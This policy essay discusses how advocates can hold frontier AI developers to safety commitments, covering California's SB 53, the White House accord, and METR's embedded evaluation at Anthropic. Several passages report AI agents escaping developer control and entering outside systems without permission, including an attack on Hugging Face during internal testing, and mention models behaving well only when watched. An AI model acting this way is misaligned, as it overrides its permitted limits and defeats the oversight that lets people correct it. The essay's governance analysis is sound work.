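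Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California opened its own investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, while it broke its internal policies and missed signs that its agents had escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages.

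The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. California can use its unfair competition law against practices that other statutes forbid, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle become part of the case. The state can also use a company's assurances as evidence that it misled people, even if no law required them. This makes published commitments more useful to later campaigns than the $1 million penalty alone would suggest.

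### Commitments without a law behind them

Critics of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could point only to the voluntary Seoul pledge of 2024, in which Google had promised to assess the risks of its frontier models and to be open about how it did so. Google made the model available to the public in March 2025 and published a short model card on its safety about three weeks later. That August, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the pledge. Google answered that it was honouring its commitments. Because Google had labelled the March version "experimental", the two sides could also disagree about whether the model had been released.

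The parliamentarians could quote the pledge, and their complaint drew press coverage. But nobody had the authority to decide what counted as a release, and Google faced no penalty if it was wrong. SB 53 leaves less room for this argument. Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The developer must publish its report by the time it deploys the model.

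Advocates can also use some companies' published frameworks to press other companies that have none. In its first campaign, in 2024, The Midas Project called on Cognition, a start-up that makes the coding agent Devin, to release an industry-standard safety policy based on testing its product for dangers. The group could find no safety policy published by Cognition, and the company had not answered its emails. The campaigners used a petition and social media, and pointed out that nearly all leading AI companies already had such a policy.

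The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, came from animal advocacy and wanted to start with a target small enough to beat. He noted that animal groups had persuaded local restaurants to drop foie gras before they took on McDonald's. A commenter on his announcement objected that Cognition seemed to build on other companies' models, so the developers of those models posed the greater danger. It is unclear whether the campaign changed anything at Cognition. SB 53 might not help with a company like this, because its duties apply only to developers that train frontier models.

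### How companies can weaken the hook

A company that can be punished for breaking its own rules has a reason to write vaguer ones. Johnston has called SB 53 a very low floor, since a company may choose any safety plan as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. After the accusations against OpenAI, a cautious lawyer might advise a developer to drop risk tiers altogether, or to promise safeguards only "where appropriate". The Midas Project would then have much less to check.

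SB 53 limits this somewhat by listing the subjects that every framework must address. A framework that covers them in a few empty sentences would also look bad beside a competitor's. But neither constraint forces a company to be precise. According to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be as it implements the law. Advocates could therefore ask next for a minimum level of detail, such as a numerical threshold for each danger and a named safeguard that applies when a model crosses it.

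SB 53 also lets companies revise a promise before it becomes inconvenient to keep. In February, Calvin criticized OpenAI partly for neither following its plan nor updating it first. A developer has 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons for it, so it might change its rules, release a model under the new ones and publish the explanation several weeks later. Requiring developers to publish changes before they take effect would prevent this.

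Advocates will find it harder to object when a company revises its framework openly. Anthropic explained its reasons when it dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, so critics could dispute those reasons but could hardly accuse it of hiding the change. Williams and Freund think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make a promise it won't keep. They also worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, so companies may copy each other's weaker commitments as well as stronger ones.

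A third way to weaken the hook is to keep two documents. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, separate from its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI also has two documents. It calls its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to serious risks, and says that its Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices fit specific regulations. The Midas Project points out that only the Frontier Governance Framework covers loss of control, but OpenAI's recent system cards assess models under the Preparedness Framework.

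There is a reasonable case for the separation, because a company may set itself more ambitious goals if missing one does not expose it to a lawsuit, and the public can still judge it on them. But if its strictest promises are all in the voluntary document, SB 53's duty to comply may not cover them. The ban on misleading statements would still apply, because it covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk in any document, but it would not stop the company from openly abandoning a voluntary promise. Advocates who want to build on a particular commitment should therefore check which document contains it, and may need to ask the company to move it into the one the law covers.

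### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to seek changes to the law. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, especially for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential data. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

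None of the disclosure rules in force had applied to the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI revealed voluntarily. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury. They generally have to report other harm only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The July 2025 version of the bill also covered loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", which might well have included the attack. OpenAI was thus asking the state to restore, in a different form, some of what legislators had removed a year earlier.

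OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 before Governor Newsom signed it. In an August 2025 letter to him, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety, and asked California to align its rules with national standards.

On a favourable reading, OpenAI changed its position because it learned from the attack. Its own models had just done serious damage before release, and it was already paying for some of the measures it wanted to make compulsory. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes the company describing the new safeguards as a source of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Calvin mocked OpenAI's account of its past support for SB 53 but still welcomed the request. He wrote that the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is often new to policymakers, and that it helps to hear it from OpenAI.

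Sceptics think the request served OpenAI's interests. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the added costs could protect established developers from smaller rivals, though he accepted that the measures may also be necessary. OpenAI itself argued in 2025 that large firms can absorb such costs but young firms often can't. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider suggested that OpenAI could also benefit by advertising how good its unreleased models are at hacking and then taking credit for slowing them down.

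Kimura's argument depends on who would have to comply. SB 53's heaviest duties start at $500 million in annual revenue, so if legislators kept that threshold, small start-ups would be exempt from the amendment's duties too. If OpenAI had a commercial motive, it more plausibly wanted its large competitors to bear the costs it had already taken on. It could also have been sincerely concerned about safety, and campaigners can support the amendment without knowing its motive.

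In the last days of California's legislative session, OpenAI publicly asked for legal duties that apply before a model's release. It was doubtful whether legislators could act in time, and OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor its models during training if they didn't. Advocates can still quote the request if the company opposes a stricter version.

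## Which demands can a company meet by renaming what it already does?

A company can meet a demand by renaming an existing practice whenever outsiders cannot tell the renamed practice from a new one. Campaigners can accidentally encourage this because they reward what they can see. In *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, writes that campaigns use publicity to change a company's incentives, but can easily push the company to look better rather than behave better. He compares this to specification gaming, in which an AI system satisfies the literal terms of its goal without doing what its designers wanted.

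### Why companies relabel

Suppose a genuine measure would cost a company *m*, while relabeling an existing practice would cost *r*. Someone exposes the relabeling with probability *q*, and exposure costs the company *L*. A company that considers only money will relabel when

*r* + *qL* < *m*

Suppose, with invented figures, that a real audit programme costs $20 million, a press release about existing tests costs $200,000, and being exposed for relabeling costs $50 million (*L*). If the chance of exposure (*q*) is 5 percent, relabeling has an expected cost of $2.7 million, so the company issues the press release. If an outside checker raises the chance to 50 percent, the expected cost is $25.2 million, and the real audit is cheaper. Campaigners often have little control over *L*, but how they word the demand has a large effect on *q*.

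Companies can relabel existing work in good faith, since staff who believe their safety work is good will naturally describe it in the terms of whatever demand they receive. Sometimes they are right, and the existing practice fully meets the demand. The campaign then changes nothing immediately, although the company may find the practice harder to drop after promising it publicly.

Johnston learned how much wording matters when he campaigned for The Humane League, an animal charity. Food companies were happy to say that they were committed to animal welfare and would strive to give their animals healthy lives, but they were much more reluctant to promise to meet the United Egg Producers' certified cage-free guidelines, because that promise exposed them to liability. An inspector can check whether a barn meets the guidelines, but not whether a company is striving. The United Egg Producers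 is the egg farmers' own association, so campaigners can use a standard the industry wrote if it is specific.

Animal groups also made a demand before the standard for meeting it existed. They wanted companies to raise slower-growing breeds of chicken but did not know which breeds were best. Companies therefore agreed to use, by 2024, breeds that the certifier Global Animal Partnership would approve after completing research with the University of Guelph. An AI developer could similarly agree now to run whatever tests a named body later approves, and to publish the results. Johnston could not find a trusted body to play this role in AI. He also warned against tying the promise to one company that designs tests, since its standards could fall later.

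### Should campaigners praise a partial step?

Johnston wrote his post in response to a campaign against responsible scaling policies, Anthropic's name for its safety frameworks. The campaigners ran advertisements quoting AI leaders who had acknowledged that the technology could end in catastrophe. Johnston welcomed the leaders' openness and thought companies should get credit for publishing even inadequate safety policies. If campaigners use these statements and policies against the people and companies that made them, he argued, both may disclose less. The most candid companies would also face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet.

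He preferred the approach of the charity Mercy For Animals, which publicly commended the restaurant chain Popeyes for a pledge on the treatment of chickens. By praising Popeyes, the charity showed competitors that they would get good publicity for moving first and bad publicity for lagging behind. It presumably did not think Popeyes had solved the problem.

Some readers disagreed. One thought the public would be right to feel outraged that people who see a serious risk of catastrophe are building the technology anyway. This reader also said that, from the campaigners' point of view, the companies were already behaving badly by scaling up unsafe models, so there was no cooperation to reward. Another reader wanted more praise and more pressure at once, perhaps from different organisations. He changed his mind after Johnston replied that radical groups may make moderate reforms more acceptable,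 but that attacks on the reforms themselves are different. In Johnston's experience, activists who called cage-free farming a scam strengthened a myth that the reform was meaningless, although evidence showed that it cut the hours hens spend suffering by nearly half.

Johnston's argument is persuasive when a step changes what a company does. But if campaigners praise a relabeled practice, they teach every competitor that relabeling is enough. Before they respond, they need to know whether the company has changed anything, and they can tell only if their original demand was specific.

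### What happened to the 2023 White House commitments

Johnston worried that AI companies' early pledges, including their 2023 voluntary commitments to the White House, would resemble the vague welfare pledges. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later checked what the companies had published about those commitments. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The eight commitments covered subjects such as testing models, protecting them from theft, watermarking their output and reporting their limitations.

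The commitments did not specify what would count as keeping them, so Wang and colleagues divided the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, they turned a commitment on societal risks into four indicators, including whether the company "empowers" its trust and safety teams. A company earned a point for an indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

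OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The average was 53 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places, each with at least 60 percent. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, which may explain part of its low score.

The companies did worst on the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero, including Meta and Nvidia. This does not prove that their security was poor, since some of them largely do not develop models and a company may have good reasons to keep its defences secret. But Wang and colleagues think that most companies could disclose more without harming their security or finances. A developer could surely confirm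 that it has a programme to detect insider threats without explaining how it works.

A score based on what companies disclose cannot show whether they changed their conduct. A zero may mean that the company did nothing, that it acted without publishing anything, or that the search missed the evidence. A company may also earn a point for a practice it began before making the promise. When the researchers used an AI search tool to find extra documents, they asked what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, about six months before anyone signed. A company could also raise its score by publishing more about what it already did. The study therefore measures how well companies documented their promises. OpenAI's top score was of little use in predicting the 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

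The first version of the commitments was also weak because it covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market. A company slightly behind the leaders could sign it without having any model it applied to. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best model.

### The White House accord of September 2026

Three years later, companies made similar promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, better known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*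 (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). All the companies except xAI had also made the 2023 commitments, which included internal and external testing of their models for dangerous behaviour.

Under the accord, each company sets up four layers of control. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reproduces much of the accord's wording.

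The company must have "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Large developers can point to the safety frameworks that SB 53 already requires. Nobody has defined "robust". The most specific part is a promise to ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects this promise to recent incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation. Outsiders may well learn of another such incident, but the company could still reply that it had promised to put controls in place and had done so.

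It must also "empower an internal team" to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. A developer with safety staff can give an existing team this task. The clause does not require the team to be separate from the people who run the controls, and does not give the team authority to delay a release.

An "independent external auditor or evaluator" then assesses whether the controls work. Anthropic had promised less than three weeks earlier to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI already published some outside test results, so both had obvious candidates for this role. But testing what a model can do is different from checking whether a company's controls work. Because the accord allows an "evaluator", a company may be tempted to present model testing as a check on its controls. The accord also does not define independence, so a firm that earns much of its income from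 one developer might qualify.

The final demand is that an independent board committee receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor. OpenAI's board formed a safety and security committee in 2024, so OpenAI may only have to add these reports to that committee's agenda. Independence is again the difficulty. At Meta, for example, the committee would belong to a board chaired by Mark Zuckerberg, who is also the chief executive.

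The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published five after a meeting with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What each company committed to | What would clearly be a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Having no such team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Having no signed contract |
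| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Announcing nothing |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Having no written standards |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check whether the company is keeping the accord | Making no attempt to convene it |

These commitments are easy to meet. A company could hire its auditor on December 31 for a two-week project because, as Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The standards due in January are "internal", so a company can meet that deadline even if its standards are lax. The board commitment is the weakest because a company that tries and fails has still kept it. In the White House statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to" have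 the committee meet.

It is also unclear who would declare a breach. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump then set up a task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The task force negotiated the December dates. The chairman's role could matter because the commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. A company that falsely announced it had hired an auditor might face more legal trouble for the false statement than for failing to hire one.

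In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish its voluntary framework for vetting frontier models before release, and that only participating companies would know the details. A company could claim to follow that framework, and outsiders could not check. The Dumfries House Principles, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft signed in time for a December announcement, are public, but some of their language is hard to test. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the principles commit developers to "a human-centred approach" to AI. Any company that makes products for people could say it already takes this approach.

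### Can a weak pledge still be useful?

Supporters can accept much of this criticism and still defend the accord. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions open. Zuckerberg told reporters it was "a start". Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thinks it balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, which companies also need in order to improve safety.

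The best argument for this demand is that the same wording requires more change from laggards. Anthropic may have to change very little to satisfy the audit clause, but a signatory with no outside auditor must find one within weeks. xAI did not join the 2023 commitments, so its signature is probably worth more than those of companies that had already promised similar things. However, Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 but not in 2026.

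The dates also help, because on 1 January 2027 a journalist can ask all six companies who their auditor is and what the contract covers. A company that refuses to answer will look worse if the other five reply. Nobody could ask such a specific question about the 2023 commitments, which had no system for monitoring or reporting progress.

The accord may also make legislation easier. It includes the sentence "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." A legislator who proposes compulsory audits can now answer industry objections by pointing out that six companies have accepted audits in principle. The auditors those companies hire will also have about a year of experience before the Illinois audit duty begins in 2028.

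The 2023 commitments are a discouraging precedent, though. Companies said they would last until regulations on the same issues came into force, and by September 2026 Congress was still at an impasse. Trump continues to oppose federal legislation, and on the day the accord was signed he promised never to "stifle" the technology. Opponents of legislation can cite the accord as proof that no law is needed. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who criticised the accord's broad language, told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

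If Congress codified the accord word for word, officials and courts would have to decide what "robust" and "independent" mean, and the companies would lobby for definitions they could easily meet. Advocates would do better to settle the definitions while the pledges are still voluntary. They could start by asking the six companies to publish their audit contracts and internal standards in January.

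### How to write a demand that is hard to relabel

Wang and colleagues conclude from the 2023 experience that a commitment should state its goal and the evidence that would show it was completed, fit the company's role in the industry, and let the public verify the result. They suggest, for example, that six months after making a commitment, companies publish a report on what they changed because of it.

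Advocates can turn this advice into five parts of a well-drafted demand:

- **A named standard**, so that the company cannot choose an easier one afterwards.
- **A scope that includes internal use**, because a model can do damage before release, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.
- **A date** for finishing the work as well as for starting it.
- **Outside confirmation** by someone the company does not control.
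- **A published result**, including any failure.

A company is more likely to refuse a demand that has all five parts. Campaigners who have to compromise should usually keep the date and the published result. Neither is much of a burden to a company that means to keep its promise, and without them nobody will know whether it did. Campaigners can leave details of the standard to a named certifier, as the animal groups did with chicken breeds. For the security of model weights, they can cite the five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute. A developer at Level 3 could probably stop organised criminals and disloyal employees from stealing its weights, but not the most capable governments.

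The sample wording below is deliberately strict, and a real agreement would also have to define its terms.

| Demand | Cheapest way to claim compliance | Wording that closes this route |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Retitle an existing policy and promise safeguards "where appropriate" | "By 31 March 2027 we will publish a measurable threshold and a specific safeguard for each catastrophic risk in SB 53, covering internal use as well as release. An outside reviewer will check that the thresholds are testable, and we will publish the review." |
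| Test models before release | Call the company's own testers an independent team | "Before we release a model or use it widely inside the company, an outside tester will run the tests approved by the certifier named in this agreement. We will publish the results no later than the day of release or wide internal use." |
| Hire an external auditor | Sign a short contract with a firm that already tests the company's models | "By 30 June 2027 an auditor with no other business with us will finish checking whether we followed our published framework, including in internal use. The auditor will publish its conclusions and list any access we refused." |
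| Protect model weights | Say that security is a priority and that the details are confidential | "By 30 September 2027 we will protect the weights of all our frontier models, released or not, to RAND Level 3. An outside security firm will test this, and we will publish whether we passed." |
| Report safety incidents | Count only cases that cause serious harm after release | "From 1 February 2027 we will publish, within SB 53's 15-day limit, every case in which a model enters an outside system without permission, including during training, testing and internal use. An outside evaluator will check our logs every three months for missing cases and publish the findings." |
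| Stop at a dangerous level of capability | Let the company's own staff decide whether a model has reached the level | "If a model reaches the Critical level in our framework as published on 1 January 2027, we will stop training it and using it internally within 24 hours. An outside evaluator will decide whether it has reached that level, and will publish the decision within 30 days." |

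## How much outside verification can be demanded, and in what steps?

Outsiders can confirm that a developer kept a promise only if the developer lets them see the relevant evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic already let METR, a nonprofit evaluator, test some of their models before release. Advocates can ask for much more, up to permanent access to a developer's staff, records and computing hardware.

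### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) ranks audits on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level describes how much confidence an auditor's conclusion deserves, whether that conclusion is good or bad for the company. Several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they know the work well but also stand to benefit if demand for it grows.

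| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Example of what it can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with some safeguards switched off, and a little internal information | Nearly everything the company says about itself | Three weeks of testing found no sign that this system can reliably help with new cyberattacks |
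| AAL-2, moderate | Several months at least | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems, safety documents, records of computing use, and staff interviews | That the areas it sampled are typical, and that the company is not actively deceiving it | The company's own test results can be reproduced, and it followed its release procedure for this model |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has carried out no secret training run above an agreed size |
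| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across the hardware, several independent teams, and unannounced inspections | That nobody has found a flaw in well-studied cryptography or a completely new way to cheat | The company obeyed an agreed restriction, even allowing for attempts to evade it |

At AAL-1 the auditor relies heavily on the company's statements. At AAL-2 the auditor still reads the company's documents but bases its conclusions mainly on evidence it has gathered itself, for example by repeating some of the company's safety tests. An AAL-2 auditor can catch carelessness and notice when a company has reported only its favourable results, but would probably miss a well-hidden fraud.

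AAL-3 would uncover most concealment, but Brundage and colleagues think that when the stakes are very high, someone who expects the company to exploit every chance to cheat would not rely on it. AAL-4 is meant to satisfy even that person. Governments might need it to verify a US-China agreement on AI safety.

A short audit can be accurate about one product and still misleading about the company, a problem Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. An auditor might find that a public chatbot is well controlled without examining an unreleased model that runs inside the company with wider permissions. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so an AAL-1 audit of OpenAI's public products would probably have missed the danger. A company might also protect its public service well but leave its model weights exposed to theft.

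Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the front. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon, and they called both dates uncertain.

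They also give rough cost estimates, which they call very uncertain. An AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and either of the higher levels several million dollars a year. These sums are negligible for the largest developers, so one that refuses an AAL-2 audit is more likely to be worried about its secrets, its schedule or what the auditor will find than about the price.

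### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators, the first step in Amodei's September plan, would work inside a company continuously instead of arriving for a single audit. They would check the company's commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished model. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that they could follow decisions about how models are built and speak directly to employees.

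They would have access similar to that of the bank supervisors Amodei compares them to, but much less authority. A bank supervisor works for the state, which can punish the bank, and the bank cannot end the arrangement if it dislikes the findings. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not, because it is not meaningfully independent, has too few staff, and has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He says an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

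Anthropic has since made arrangements with several evaluators:

- On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will test models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work.
- On 15 October it announced that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six people have company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools.
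- It is also working with SecureBio, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR publishes its own results and that Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions. But Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. An evaluator under these terms can announce a problem but may be unable to publish the evidence for it.

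### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence of what deep access can achieve is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how quickly Anthropic's models are improving, published on 5 November. METR had access from 12 August, a month before Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, until 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took about two and a half full-time staff, who conducted around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

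METR asked whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated, and how much of any acceleration came from AI. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, and may not hold for work with vaguer goals. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

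Part of the evidence came from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic may have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make its later progress look faster.

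METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, holding Anthropic back.

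Outsiders could not have reached these conclusions from public information. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the scores of public models alone are consistent with a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The scores of unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more likely. Interviews and staff surveys would not have been enough either. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which is far higher than METR's estimate of how much faster the models were improving.

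#### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment. METR could state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative for those conclusions. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

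Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR recorded this reason without endorsing it, and that METR thought readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

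Anthropic's reason has merit, because if a company has found a way to make AI research much faster, publishing the details could speed up the race that most advocates want to slow. But a company could use the same argument to hide whatever evidence would most alarm the public. Outsiders cannot tell from a redacted report which of these reasons the company had for withholding material.

#### The August risk report

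On the same day, METR published a second document, about a report that Anthropic had issued in August. According to Brinsa, the public version described a significant speed-up from AI, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, which METR also read, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

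METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. But it judges that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, and finds it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, went further and concluded from her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had been crossed. Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed.

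METR (2026) had already criticized the company in May, finding that the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few participants and badly framed questions. These reviews count against Gyges's charge that METR is too close to Anthropic to check it. The November assessment is weaker evidence of independence, since Anthropic was about to sell shares and investors may welcome the news that a company's models are improving unusually fast. Neither review weakens his point about authority, because Anthropic could decline individual requests for data and METR could do no more than disclose which data it had not received.

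The assessment comes closest to AAL-2 on Brundage and colleagues' scale, because it lasted months and METR examined internal records and interviewed staff. But METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, and it investigated only one question about one kind of risk. Advocates who cite the assessment as proof that a full AAL-2 audit is practicable would be overstating the case.

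### What the audit laws require

Illinois has adopted the strongest audit duty of any state. Its SB 315 requires the largest frontier developers to commission an independent audit every year from 2028 and includes provisions on the auditor's access and on publication. The auditor checks a developer against its own framework, so with enough access the auditor could reach a conclusion typical of AAL-2, such as that the company followed its release procedure.

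Several bills deal with the auditors. California's AB 1405, as Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, so the public would at least know who they are. Under SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it the same year, the attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would gain some protection against lawsuits over harm. Virginia's HB 797 also centres on independent verification organisations.

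SB 813 would offer legal protection to companies that get certified, which would give them a reason to seek outside checks before anyone forces them to, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. If certifiers earn their income from the companies they certify, strict ones could lose business.

To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit standards body, an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American listed companies. Government would give final approval to the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be independent of any single developer, and they hope it could revise its rules at private-sector speed. AI developers would probably try to influence those rules, but they would have to do so through one public process instead of dozens of private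 contracts.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that federal law require frontier developers to publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. A large developer has therefore accepted a legal duty in principle. Advocates can now concentrate on what counts as "qualified" and whether the company chooses the evaluator.

### What limits outside auditors

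#### Staff

METR spent about 27 person-weeks on a single question at a single company. Repeating that work every quarter at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take about 13 full-time people. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms. If each of these four areas needed as much work as METR's question, the audits would take about 50 people. This estimate is rough, since a real audit would raise many questions in each area.

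Fifty people would be a small staff for a large accounting firm, but few people have the skills to audit frontier AI. An auditor must understand how tests can go wrong, including when a model behaves well only because it is being watched. The people who know most about this often work for the developers, on pay that a nonprofit would struggle to match. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

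Money to expand auditing is arriving. METR's *Updates* reports that METR raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, and Accenture and Anthropic plan to spend far more. But all six signatories of the accord must hire an auditor by the end of December 2026, so demand will grow before anyone has trained many new auditors.

#### Payment

METR accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it free use of their models, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. By contrast, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, and that Anthropic said when announcing this that pooled or government funding would be better.

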